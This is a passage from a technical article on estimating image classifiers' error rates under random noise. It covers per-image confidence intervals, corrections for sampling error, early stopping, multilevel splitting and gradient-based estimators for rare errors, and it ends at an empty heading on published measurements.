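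The benefit can extend to other types of noise. In Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, training on Gaussian noise with a sigma of up to 0.1 raised accuracy on images with shot noise from 59.3% to 91.8%, but lowered it on images with altered contrast from 92.2% to 58.9%. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* found that training on one kind of damage usually gives little protection against others. A curve for one type of noise is therefore little help in predicting accuracy on images with blur or fog, however the classifier was trained.

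When comparing classifiers, it helps to give them all the same noisy copies, as *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026) does for models that answer questions about images. Otherwise, part of the difference between two curves may come from random differences in the noise.

### What to report

The noise protocol in *ConwayNet* is a good model. It gives a formula and strength for each type of noise, and specifies the order of the steps: scale the pixels, add noise, clip, round and normalize. To make a cumulative curve reproducible, a tester needs to state:

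- the type and strength of the noise, the pixel scale, and whether the noise acts on whole pixels or on separate color values
- the order of clipping, rounding, compression and normalization, with the code and random seeds
- whether an error means a departure from the true label or from the clean prediction, and how many clean errors the curve includes
- the test set, the image size, and the method of choosing any subsample
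- the exact classifier, its accuracy without noise, and any noise used in its training
- the number of noise draws per image, and whether all classifiers received the same ones

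## Sampling each image and drawing the cumulative curve

Two noisy copies per image are enough to estimate the mean and variance of the error rates, but the cumulative curve needs an estimate for every image. To draw it, the tester:

1. generates n independent noisy copies of each of the N test images
2. counts the copies of image i that the classifier gets wrong, k_i, and estimates the noise error rate as k_i/n
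3. calculates a confidence interval for p_i from k_i and n
4. plots, for each threshold t, the share of images whose estimate is at least t

The tester should keep the counts as well as the finished curve, because the corrections described below start from the counts.

### An interval for each image

Since the noise draws are independent, k_i follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p_i. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses this distribution directly. The upper limit of a 95% interval is the largest error rate at which k_i or fewer errors would still occur more than 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the smallest rate at which k_i or more errors would occur that often. One error in 100 draws gives an interval from 0.03% to 5.4%. A hundred errors in 10,000 draws is the same observed rate but gives an interval from 0.8% to 1.2%. The usual normal approximation works badly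 for small counts, and its lower limit for one error in 100 draws is negative.

Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider than they need to be. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that n draws can produce only n + 1 error counts, and so only n + 1 intervals, which means the coverage can equal the stated level for only a few values of the true rate. Voráček's alternative uses an extra random number to choose a limit between those for neighboring counts, which makes the coverage exact. For an image with no errors, the one-sided 95% upper limit then averages about 2/n instead of 3/n. But two testers with identical counts can report different intervals.

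Each image needs only one interval because a label is either right or wrong. Randomized smoothing sometimes requires limits for the two most frequent labels at once. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample to earlier work, including Voráček's, that split the permitted failure probability between the two labels. If the same draws also determine which two labels are most frequent, the tester has to divide that probability by the number of classes. Delattre and colleagues reduce this penalty by using a separate first sample to merge the rare labels into groups.

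### What a given number of draws can resolve

An image that never fails in n draws may still have a noise error rate above zero. If its error rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is close to 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Zero errors in 100 draws therefore shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3%.

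| Draws per image | Upper limit after zero errors | 95% interval if 1% of the copies fail | Total draws for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 0.03% to 5.4% | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.8% to 1.2% | 100 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.94% to 1.06% | 1 billion |

All three sample sizes appear in published work. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* uses 100 draws to guess an image's most frequent label, then 100,000 new draws to estimate p_A, the probability of that label. Han and colleagues found that estimates for small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 took about 10,000 draws per image to stabilize.

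The number of noise draws needed per image depends on what is being measured. A smoothed classifier only has to identify the most frequent label, and it abstains if no label is clearly ahead. In the ImageNet experiments of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Estimating small error rates takes far more draws. With 100,000 draws, each CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on a graphics card of the time, or about 42 hours for the full test set. Each ImageNet image took 110 seconds, so all 50,000 validation images would have taken about 64 days. The paper used 500 of them.

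The number of draws can also cause a drop in the curve that looks like a property of the classifier. In the same paper, certified accuracy declines gradually as the radius grows, then suddenly falls to zero. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label, the lower limit on p_A at 99.9% confidence is 0.99993, which corresponds to a radius of about 3.8 sigma, so no image can receive a larger guaranteed radius, however robust the classifier is.

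An image with no observed errors has no position on the logarithmic axis of a cumulative error curve. Its true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3/n, where n is the number of noise samples drawn for that image. The tester can shade the part of the chart below 3/n and state how many images had no errors. Rare-event methods can estimate smaller rates.

### How sampling error distorts the curve

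Suppose every image has a true noise error rate of 1%, as in the even test set, and the tester draws 100 noisy copies of each. About 37% of the images will show no errors, another 37% will show one, and 26% will show two or more. The raw curve will slope down gradually, even though the true curve has a single vertical drop.

| Threshold t | True curve | Raw curve, 100 draws | Raw curve, 10,000 draws |
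|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% | 100% | 63% | 51% |
| 2% | 0% | 26% | 0% |
| 3% | 0% | 8% | 0% |

With 10,000 draws, the raw curve is close to correct except near 1%. Its height at exactly 1% is still wrong because about half of the estimates fall just below the true rate. This is a reason not to place a threshold where many images have nearly the same rate.

Sampling error also makes the errors look more concentrated. If the tester ranks the images by their counts from 100 draws, the top 10% appear to account for 30% of the errors. Their true share is 10%, and they reached the top only by chance. The tester can avoid this bias by ranking the images with half of the draws and calculating their share of errors from the other half, which would give about 10% in this example. Randomized smoothing prevents the same kind of bias by using separate draws to pick a label and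 to estimate its probability.

The concentrated test set does not have this problem. Each of its images either always fails or never fails, so the raw curve is exact after a single draw. In general, sampling adds a variance of p_i(1 − p_i)/n to each estimate. This variance is largest for images that fail about half the time, but relative to the rate itself, the distortion is worst for small rates. At a true rate of 1% and 100 draws, the standard deviation of the estimate is also about 1%.

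Confidence intervals for individual images do not fully solve the problem, because a test set has so many images. Suppose the tester calls an image fragile if its entire 95% interval is above 1%. With 100 draws per image, that requires at least four errors. In the even test set, where no image has a rate above 1%, about 184 of the 10,000 images would still be called fragile by chance.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* gives a correction for the share of images with a guaranteed radius, and the same argument works for fragile images. Let Y be the number of images that qualify, and let α be the greatest probability that an image qualifies wrongly. Then with probability at least 1 − ρ:

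true share ≥ [ Y/N − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/N) − ln(1/ρ)/(3N) ] / (1 − α)

With 10,000 images and a ρ of 5%, the correction subtracts about 2.9 percentage points if α is 2.5%, which is too much to detect a fragile group of 1%. If α is 0.1%, it subtracts only about 0.2 points, but an image then needs six errors in 100 draws to be counted instead of four, so the count misses more fragile images.

### Estimating the distribution directly

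The tester can also estimate the distribution of error rates from all the counts together, without first estimating each image's rate. The simplest version corrects only the variance. The average of k_i(k_i − 1)/(n(n − 1)) over the images is an unbiased estimate of the average of p_i². With two draws per image, it is the share of double failures. As in the two-draw test, subtracting the square of the average error rate gives the variance between images, with a negligible bias if N is large. In the even test set with 100 draws, the raw estimates have a variance of about 0.0001, while the corrected variance differs from zero only by chance.

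A tester who only wants to know whether the rates differ can use a formal test, but the standard chi-squared tests are unreliable when the rates are very small. *Testing Random Effects for Binomial Data* (Kania, Wasserman and Balakrishnan, 2025) corrects the bias in one of them and proves that the corrected test can detect differences with as few as two draws per unit if there are enough units.

#### Matching moments

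Tian and colleagues extend the variance correction to the averages of p_i³, p_i⁴ and so on, up to the nth power. A computer then searches for a distribution with matching averages, by assigning weights to a fine grid of possible rates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the area between the true and estimated cumulative curves is at most

π/n + 3^n × n × √(3 ln(2n/δ)/N)

For a very large number of images, this leaves an error of order 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the raw histogram. But the second term grows extremely fast with the number of draws. For 10 draws, 10,000 images and a δ of 5%, it is about 25,000, while the area between two curves cannot exceed 1. The guarantee therefore gives no useful bound for an ordinary test set.

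The method does much better in practice. Tian and colleagues tested it on 25,156 airline flights, each with at least 50 records of whether it left at least 15 minutes late. Using only 6 or 10 records per flight, they recovered a curve close to the one from the full records. This is encouraging for noise errors, although flights are late much more often than a good classifier fails in weak noise.

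#### Maximum likelihood

Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, analyze a method that chooses the distribution under which the observed counts are most probable. It considers every distribution Q on the range from 0 to 1 and maximizes:

Σ_i log ∫ y^(k_i) (1 − y)^(n − k_i) dQ(y)

Each term averages the probability of one image's result over the possible error rates y, leaving out a constant. Unlike the beta-binomial model, the method does not assume any particular shape for Q. It also has no settings to tune, and a computer can find a solution efficiently because the problem is convex. Vinayak and colleagues compare the worst-case errors of the three approaches:

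| Method | Order of the area between the true and estimated curves |
|---|---|
| Raw histogram | 1/√n + 1/√N |
| Moment matching | 1/n for n up to order log N, but fails for larger n |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/n for n up to order log N, then 1/√(n log N) for n up to about N^(2/9) |

Moment matching fails at larger n because the averages of high powers become too noisy. For maximum likelihood on a typical test set of 10,000 images, log N is about 9 and N^(2/9) is about 8, so the proof covers only around ten draws per image if the unknown constants are near one. Vinayak and colleagues conjecture that the true limit is about N^(2/3), or 464 draws. If they are right, 100 draws per image would be within the limit, and the worst-case error would be about a third of the raw histogram's. When n is much larger than N, the raw histogram is already good enough.

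These are worst cases over all possible distributions. Kania and colleagues' bound for the raw histogram depends on the distribution through a term proportional to the square root of the average p_i(1 − p_i) divided by n, so a test set whose rates are mostly near zero has a much smaller absolute error than the worst case.

#### What the corrections cannot recover

Maximum likelihood sometimes has no unique answer, because different distributions can fit the same counts equally well. *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (2026) notes this problem for small numbers of draws, and includes the method in its simulations without proving anything about its accuracy. A sharp step in the fitted curve may therefore be absent from other curves that fit the counts equally well.

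Basu, Brill and Yekutieli (2023), in *Exact confidence intervals for the mixing distribution from binomial mixture distribution samples*, calculate the remaining uncertainty. Their intervals for the share of units below a threshold are valid for a distribution of any shape, and their R package, mcleod, computes them. In one simulation, they drew 80 rates from a beta distribution and ran 20 trials at each rate. The distribution's 40th percentile was 0.433. They calculated a 95% upper limit for it of 0.47 from the 80 rates themselves and 0.72 from the trial counts alone. A refinement of the method reduced the 0.72 to 0.67.

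The interval is so much wider because the method has to allow for units whose rates are exactly at a threshold. Such a unit has about an even chance of an observed rate at or below the threshold. If 40% of the units have a rate of zero and the other 60% are exactly at the threshold, about 70% appear to be at or below it, although all of them are.

The share of images that never fail is especially hard to determine. Basu and colleagues analyzed how many lymph nodes were tested and how many were malignant in each of 844 patients who had intestinal surgery. Their 90% interval for the share of patients with a malignancy rate of exactly zero was 0% to 42%. The lower limit is zero because a very small rate produces nearly the same counts as a rate of zero. Noise draws have the same limitation, so they can show that many images have low error rates but not that any image is immune to noise.

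### More images or more draws

If the test images are a random sample from a wider population, the choice of images and the noise both add to the error of the average:

variance of the average = V/N + W/(N × n)

Here V is the variance of p_i between images and W is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), as in the law of total variance. Averaging over n draws per image divides only W by n, while averaging over N images divides both V and W by N. If the total number of draws, N × n, is fixed, adding images reduces V/N and leaves W/(Nn) unchanged. The best way to estimate the average p_i is therefore to draw once on each of as many images as possible.

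New images usually cost something, since people have to collect and label them. Suppose a new image costs as much as c noise draws. The total cost is N × (c + n), and minimizing the variance for a fixed cost gives:

best n = √(c × W/V)

At an intraclass correlation of 0.5, V and W are equal. If a new image takes as many resources as 100 draws, it is then best to take 10 draws per image. At a correlation of 0.01, W is 99 times V, and the best number rises to about 100. If the tester cares only about the fixed test set and not a wider population, the first term disappears and only the total number of draws matters.

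The cumulative curve needs a different balance between images and draws per image. More images make its heights more precise, while more draws per image reduce the blurring along the threshold axis. The table shows three ways to divide a million draws among images when the average rate is 1% and the intraclass correlation is 0.5.

| Images × draws per image | Standard error of the average | 95% band around the curve | Upper limit after zero errors |
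|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 100 | 0.07 points | ±1.4 points | 3% |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 0.22 points | ±4.3 points | 0.3% |
| 100 × 10,000 | 0.70 points | ±13.6 points | 0.03% |

As a rough guide, 10/t draws per image are enough to distinguish most images with an error rate of t from those with a rate of 2t. At a threshold of 1%, this is 1,000 draws, which produce about 10 errors at a rate of 1% and 20 at a rate of 2%. Beyond that, adding images usually improves the curve more than adding draws.

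### A band around the whole curve

The bands in the table come from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which applies to any distribution. With 95% confidence, a curve from N randomly chosen images is within this distance of the population's curve at every threshold at once:

√(ln(2/0.05)/(2N)), or about 1.36/√N

The distance is 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 images and 6.1 points for 500. If two classifiers are each tested on their own random sample of 500 images, a difference of a few points may therefore be chance. Testing both on the same images makes the comparison more precise.

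This band accounts only for the choice of images. It assumes that the tester knows each image's error rate exactly, so the true curve can lie far outside a band drawn around the raw curve. In the even test set with 100 draws, the raw curve has a height of about 63% at a threshold of 1%, and the band extends from about 62% to 65%, but the true height is 100%. A tester should therefore use enough draws to make the blurring small before adding the band, or use the intervals of Basu and colleagues, which account for both sources of error.

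The band is also wide for a small group of fragile images. If 100 of 10,000 images exceed a threshold, the band for their share extends from 0% to 2.4%. For a single threshold chosen in advance, a Clopper–Pearson interval is much narrower, at 0.8% to 1.2%, but it requires enough draws per image to place nearly every image on the correct side of the threshold.

### Stopping early

Many images do not need the full number of draws. If an image fails half the time, a few dozen draws are enough to show that its rate is above 1%. But the tester cannot recalculate an ordinary 95% interval after each draw and stop once it excludes 1%. Each check is another chance for a false result, so the overall risk rises above 5%.

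A confidence sequence solves this problem by giving an interval after every draw, with a stated probability that all of the intervals contain the true rate. Voráček gives two methods for building one. The first recalculates a Clopper–Pearson interval only when the number of draws has doubled, and assigns the kth calculation a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities never add up to more than α, however long the sampling continues.

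The second method uses imaginary bets. For each candidate error rate, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next noisy copy will fail, at odds that are fair if the candidate is correct. If the candidate is correct, the gambler's money has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. The method rejects any candidate for which the money reaches 1/α, and the remaining candidates form the interval.

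Voráček compared both with a 2022 method by Horváth and colleagues, which tries up to four fixed sample sizes, from 100 to 120,000. The task was to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image has at least a given guaranteed radius, with a sigma of 1 and an error probability of 0.1%. Each radius corresponds to a maximum rate at which noisy copies may receive a label other than the most frequent one.

| Radius | Maximum rate of other labels | Average draws, fixed sizes | Average draws, doubling | Average draws, betting |
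|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 11% | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

All of these averages are far below the usual 100,000 draws. Betting had a smaller advantage over fixed sample sizes for a retrained network, where it needed 3,932 draws at the largest radius and fixed sizes needed 4,760.

The savings depend on testing only whether an image's error rate is above or below one threshold. When Voráček sampled until each confidence interval was narrower than one percentage point, at 99.9% confidence, both new methods needed nearly 200,000 draws per image on average. The resolution limit also still applies with early stopping, so showing that a rate is below t takes about 3/t draws at 95% confidence, even for an image that never fails. For a threshold of 0.01%, that is 30,000 draws.

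For a cumulative curve, a tester could give every image a few hundred draws and use the remaining draws on images near the thresholds of interest. *Uncertainty about Uncertainty* (2019) studies a similar problem, choosing which coin of unknown bias to toss next based on earlier results. After adaptive sampling, the images have different numbers of draws, so the moment formulas for a fixed n no longer apply. The raw rate k_i/n_i can also be biased, because a run of early errors may have stopped the sampling. Keeping the initial draws separate avoids both problems, because they give every image the same number of independent results.

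## Estimating error rates too small to sample directly

If a model makes no errors on 100,000 noisy copies of an image, the image's noise error rate is probably below 0.003%, but it could be one in a million or far lower. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) gives an example with an MNIST digit and uniform noise. The estimated error rate is 1.7 × 10^−7 when the noise shifts each pixel value by up to 0.18, and 2.7 × 10^−16 when the limit is 0.15. A million noisy copies would probably contain no errors in either case, although the two rates differ by a factor of more than 600 million.

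Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that a few images with high error rates usually dominate the average, so even large relative errors in the tiny rates barely change it. The tiny rates do matter on the logarithmic axis of a cumulative error curve, where they can take up most of the width. They also matter for a system that processes billions of pictures. A billion noisy pictures would produce about 170 errors at a rate of 1.7 × 10^−7, and almost certainly none at 2.7 × 10^−16.

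### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues estimate tiny rates with adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. The method needs a score that shows how close a noisy image is to an error. They use the margin

s(x) = max over i ≠ c of ( z_i(x) − z_c(x) )

where z_i is the network's raw output for class i and c is its label for the clean image. The score is negative while the network keeps that label and reaches zero when another class catches up. For an image that the network labels correctly without noise, a score of zero or more therefore means an error.

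The tester chooses a number of copies N, a quantile ρ, a number of moves M and a minimum probability P_min, then:

1. draws N noisy copies of the image and calculates their scores
2. sets a level at the score that the top fraction ρ of the copies reach, or at zero if that score is above zero
3. multiplies a running product, which starts at 1, by the fraction of copies at or above the level
4. stops if the level is zero and reports the product as the error rate, or stops and reports a rate of zero if the product is below P_min
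5. otherwise discards the copies below the level and draws N replacements at random from the survivors, so that many survivors appear several times
6. changes each copy with M small random moves, then returns to step 2

The moves in step 6 turn the duplicates into different images. They follow the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which keeps the copies distributed like the original noise, restricted to scores at or above the level. For uniform noise, the program proposes a small random step and accepts it if the new image is still inside the noise box and its score is at or above the level. Otherwise the copy stays unchanged. For Gaussian noise, the program also rejects some of the steps that lead to less probable noise. Webb and colleagues adjust the step size so that the program accepts about 23% of the proposals.

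The final product estimates the error rate because of the identity

p = P(s ≥ L_1) × P(s ≥ L_2 given s ≥ L_1) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ L_(K−1))

where L_1, L_2 and so on are the levels. Suppose the true error rate is 3 in 100 million and ρ is 0.1. Each full level contributes a factor of 0.1, so the product after seven levels is 10^−7. In the next round, about 30% of the copies already have a score of zero or more. The level is therefore zero, the last factor is 0.3, and the estimate is 10^−7 × 0.3 = 3 × 10^−8.

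With 10,000 copies and 1,000 moves per level, this example takes about 70 million evaluations of the network. If the moves made the copies fully independent, the standard error would be about 8% of the error rate. Plain sampling would need about 5 billion draws for the same precision. The advantage disappears for more common errors. With these settings, the two methods need about the same number of evaluations when the error rate is a few in a million.

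The program needs a minimum probability, P_min, because some images may have no errors within the noise box. The levels would then approach zero forever without reaching it. A positive estimate proves that errors exist, because the program has found some, and the tester can look at them. An estimate of zero means only that the program stopped at P_min.

### How well splitting worked

Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network has only six inputs, so exact verification is possible. Of 500 properties that the network should satisfy, 172 have at least one violation and 328 have none. Splitting gave a positive estimate for all 172 and zero for all 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws per property also gave zero for the 328 but missed 8 of the rarest violations. A typical splitting run took 3 seconds, compared with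 about 3 minutes for plain sampling, though the common violations required far fewer than 10 billion draws.

The quantile ρ affected accuracy more than the number of copies did. Results were similar with 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 copies, but raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.25 or 0.5 biased the estimates for rarer violations. At these higher quantiles, the number of moves also mattered. In theory, splitting has no bias if the score varies continuously and each round draws perfect samples above its level, but a limited number of moves only approximates such samples.

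Images are harder because they have many more inputs. For small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Webb and colleagues compared splitting with 5 billion plain draws on ten test images. On MNIST, about 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy, while CIFAR-10 needed more. They also found that the two methods agreed for a network with about 2 million parameters on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. These comparisons are convincing for rates that plain sampling can measure, but they cannot confirm the estimates for much smaller rates.

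In a further experiment, Webb and colleagues trained a network to resist small perturbations and tracked its error rates on 50 MNIST test images during training. They gradually raised the largest perturbation the network was trained to resist from 0.01 to 0.1 per pixel value. They measured error rates under uniform noise of three sizes and plotted the median and quartiles, with P_min set at e^−250, or about 3 × 10^−109.

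| Largest shift per pixel value | Change in error rates during training |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Most images already had extremely low rates at the start |
| 0.2 | Rates fell |
| 0.3 | Rates began to rise again after about 20 passes through the training data |

The median and quartiles suit these data because a value at P_min is only an upper limit. An ordinary mean would depend almost entirely on the worst few images. However, if more than three quarters of the images are at P_min, the median and both quartiles are also at P_min, and the plot doesn't show the exceptions.

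The appendix plots the images separately, but gives their number as 40 instead of 50. The images began with very different error rates, and training helped some much more than others. After training, one image was still not robust to shifts of up to 0.1, the size that training targeted.

### When the copies move too slowly

Splitting can give badly wrong answers if the moves leave the copies too close to where they started, a problem statisticians call poor mixing. The survivors of one level then cover only a small part of the next, and the program may miss the routes to an error. Tit and colleagues tested for this on the MNIST digit with an error rate of about 2.7 × 10^−16. With 20 moves per level, Webb and colleagues' program gave estimates that were too low by many orders of magnitude. The estimates rose with more moves and reached the right size at about 500 per level.

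The results on ImageNet photographs were worse. For one photograph and the ResNet18 network, the program returned zero even with large numbers of copies and moves, while the reference estimate was 1.1 × 10^−8. That reference came from Tit and colleagues' own method, but about a billion plain draws would be enough to check it.

Their method uses the network's gradient, which shows how each pixel value affects the score. It gives each copy a weight of e^(−βV), where V is the distance of its score below zero, instead of discarding every copy below a level. The program raises β in stages, so copies far from an error gradually count less. Between stages, the gradient steers the moves towards errors, and an acceptance rule corrects for this bias. About ten moves per stage were enough for the MNIST digit, compared with 500 for ordinary splitting.

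The advantage of using gradients depends on how rare the errors are. On a linear test problem with a known error rate of 10^−6, methods with and without gradients became equally accurate as computation increased. At 10^−12, the gradient methods remained clearly better. They do not work for classifiers without useful gradients, such as random forests.

Even an unbiased method of this kind tends to give estimates that are too low, because most runs miss some of the paths to an error. An occasional run produces a much larger value, which brings the average up to the right level. A tester should therefore repeat the calculation several times and increase the number of moves. If the estimates keep rising as the number of moves increases, the copies are not yet mixing well enough.

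### Testing whether a rate is below a limit

A tester may only need to know whether an image's error rate is below a very small limit. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) introduces a variant of splitting for this. It often keeps only two noisy copies of the image. At each step, it replaces the lower-scoring copy with a moved version of the other, which must score higher than the copy it replaces. If no error appears after a set number of steps, the method certifies the image.

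With N copies and independent replacements, the logarithm of the remaining probability falls by 1/N per step on average, so the number of steps needed grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the limit. With two copies, 64 steps are enough to test a limit of 10^−10 with at most a 1% chance of certifying an image whose error rate exceeds the limit. At 40 moves per step, this takes about 2,600 evaluations of the network. Plain sampling would need 46 billion draws without an error to support the same conclusion.

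The 1% guarantee holds only if the replacements are close to independent, so poor mixing can also cause false certificates. In a test on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the program certified 9 cases in which an exact verifier had found violations. Tit and colleagues attribute this to violations rarer than their limit of 10^−50. But the program would also have certified these cases if the violations were more common and its copies never reached them, and ten identical repeats do not rule this out.

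Applied to many images, the test gives one point near the left end of a cumulative error curve. On 100 ImageNet photographs that each network labelled correctly without noise, with a limit of 10^−15, it certified these shares:

| Largest shift per pixel value | MobileNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 71% | 81% |
| 0.03 | 64% | 71% |
| 0.06 | 50% | 59% |

For MobileNet at 0.06, about half the photographs have a noise error rate above 10^−15, and the rest seem to fall below it. The certified shares may be too high, because the program used only 20 simple random moves per step and the same researchers later found that such moves often miss errors.

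Some verification methods can give a lower bound on the share of images with no errors in the box, because they certify only images they can prove have none and may miss others. The splitting test gives an upper bound because it always certifies an image that has no errors. On MNIST, at a maximum shift of 0.015, one such verification method certified 82% of images and the splitting test, with a limit of 10^−35, certified 99%. At 0.1, the figures were 22% and 85%, which leaves a wide range for the true share.

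### Replacing the classifier with a linear one

Han and colleagues avoid most of the sampling by treating the classifier as linear near the image. For two classes, let g(x) be the output for the predicted class minus the output for the other one. The network changes its label when g falls below zero. If g is linear, the image's distance from the boundary is g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖, where ∇g is the gradient and ‖ ‖ denotes its length. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and for Gaussian noise this part has a standard deviation of sigma. This gives:

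error rate = Φ( −g(x) / (σ‖∇g(x)‖) )

If the boundary is 0.5 away and sigma is 0.1, the error rate is Φ(−5), or about 2.9 × 10^−7. This calculation requires a single gradient. Han and colleagues call it the Taylor estimator because its linear approximation is a first-order Taylor expansion.

With more than two classes, there is a boundary for every other class i. Han and colleagues calculate g_i as the predicted class's output minus that of class i, then divide each g_i by σ‖∇g_i‖ to get z_i. Adding up the error rates for the separate boundaries would count some noisy images more than once, because they lie beyond several boundaries. The exact formula for a linear classifier is instead:

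error rate = 1 − Φ_R( z_1, …, z_(C−1) )

Here C is the number of classes, and Φ_R is the probability that C − 1 normal variables are all below their z values. The correlations R between these variables come from the angles between the boundaries. Computing Φ_R usually requires sampling too, but in only 9 dimensions for CIFAR-10 instead of 3,072. For very small rates, a simpler check is that the total error rate must lie between the largest of the separate rates Φ(−z_i) and their sum. With ten classes, these limits differ by at most a factor of nine.

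Han and colleagues also offer a faster approximation to Φ_R, 1/(1 + Σ e^(−z_i)), which they found worked well in practice. It is unsuitable for tiny error rates. With two classes and z = 5, it gives an error rate of 0.7%, more than 20,000 times the correct value.

The MMSE (minimum mean squared error) estimator approximates the classifier with a linear function fitted over the whole range of the noise. In the formulas above, it replaces g_i and its gradient with their averages over several noisy copies of the image. This helps when the boundary curves around the image. As an extreme case, suppose the network labels a CIFAR-10 image correctly up to a distance of 5 in every direction and incorrectly beyond that. At a sigma of 0.1, noisy copies are about 5.5 away from the image, so the network mislabels nearly all of them. If g is 25 minus the squared distance, its gradient at the clean image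 is zero, and the Taylor estimator gives an error rate of 0%. The average of g over the noisy copies is negative, so the MMSE estimator correctly gives about 100%.

For boundaries described by a quadratic formula, Han and colleagues prove limits on the error of both estimators. With two classes, the limits grow in proportion to sigma and to the curvature. The MMSE limit depends on curvature only through the difference between the greatest curvature and the average, so it is zero if the boundary curves equally in every direction. These limits apply to the absolute error, and an estimate within 0.001 of the true rate can still be useless if the true rate is 10^−8.

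Han and colleagues compared both estimators with 10,000 plain draws per image, mainly for a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10. The estimates were close to plain sampling at small sigma and became less accurate as sigma increased. MMSE was the most accurate, and Taylor was slightly less accurate. The network's confidence score was much worse, partly because it does not depend on sigma. For networks trained to have smaller gradients, the MMSE estimates stayed accurate at larger sigma. For linear classifiers, both estimators were accurate throughout.

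These results do not show that the estimators work for tiny rates, because 10,000 draws cannot measure anything much below 0.03%. Better validation would require many more draws. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about language models, where some reference values rest on about four observed events. A count of four has a relative standard error of 50%, and reducing this to 14% takes about 50 events.

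The estimators are very fast. Han and colleagues report these times for 50 CIFAR-10 images at a sigma of 0.1:

| Method | Noisy copies per image | Processor | Graphics card | Graphics card, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 10,000 | 1 h 41 min 11 s | 19 min 56 s | 35 s |
| Taylor | none | 8 s | 2 s | under 1 s |
| MMSE | 5 | 41 s | 6 s | 2 s |

Processing many noisy copies at once removes much of the difference. The MMSE times are for 5 copies per image, which Han and colleagues consider enough for a stable estimate, but their accuracy tests used 500.

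### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost for one image | Typical error | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | About 10/p draws for a relative error of 30% | None on average | Too few draws to see any errors |
| Splitting | Tens of millions of evaluations for rare errors at Webb and colleagues' settings | Usually too low | Poor mixing |
| Splitting with gradients | Far fewer moves | Usually too low, but less so | Poor mixing, or no usable gradient |
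| Taylor | Gradients at the clean image | Too low or too high | Curved boundaries |
| MMSE | Gradients at a few noisy copies | Too low or too high | Boundaries that curve more in some directions than others |

None of these methods reliably finds a very small pocket of errors surrounded by correctly labelled images. A linear approximation cannot represent such a pocket. Splitting can reach it only if the score rises along the way; otherwise the copies may all move towards another boundary. Webb and colleagues note that errors can also occupy a region with a probability below P_min, or exactly zero. An attacker could still use such an error, although random noise would almost never produce it.

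Newer methods try to avoid some of these problems. *SCARCE* (2026) uses examples to learn where the rare errors are, instead of using a fixed score. On MNIST images with random perturbations, its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of a carefully tuned version of subset simulation, a method similar to splitting. Subset simulation overestimated the rates in that test, so the usual tendency towards low estimates does not always hold.

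Another approach, importance sampling, draws noise from a distribution that produces errors more often, then gives each error a smaller weight to correct for this. Webb and colleagues rejected it because it usually works poorly with many inputs. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) nevertheless includes a ResNet among its tests. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use a version for language-model events as rare as one in a billion.

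A tiny error rate also depends heavily on the assumed noise, as the MNIST digit shows. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that testers rarely know the true noise distribution. They search within fixed limits for the distribution that causes the most errors, and find higher error rates than with the usual distributions. An estimate of 10^−16 for uniform noise therefore gives little information about the error rate with a real camera, whose noise may sometimes be much stronger.

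For a whole test set, the tester can start with plain sampling and use the slower methods only for images without observed errors. At three minutes per image, splitting would take about three weeks for 10,000 images, while MMSE would take 7 to 20 minutes at the speeds in Han and colleagues' table. The tester could therefore use MMSE to roughly rank the images by error rate, then run splitting on a random sample from each part of the range. Repeating the comparison at a larger sigma, where plain sampling also works, would show how far to trust either method for this classifier.

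## What published measurements show

Ford and colleagues published a cumulative error curve for two CIFAR-10 networks in 2019. Other papers report quantile accuracy or certified accuracy, and simple arithmetic turns both into points on the same kind of curve. The noise in these measurements has a standard deviation ranging from about 0.02, which is very weak, to 1.0. All the networks are convolutional, so they scan an image with small learned filters. The results may not hold for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, or for multimodal models.

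### The 2019 curve

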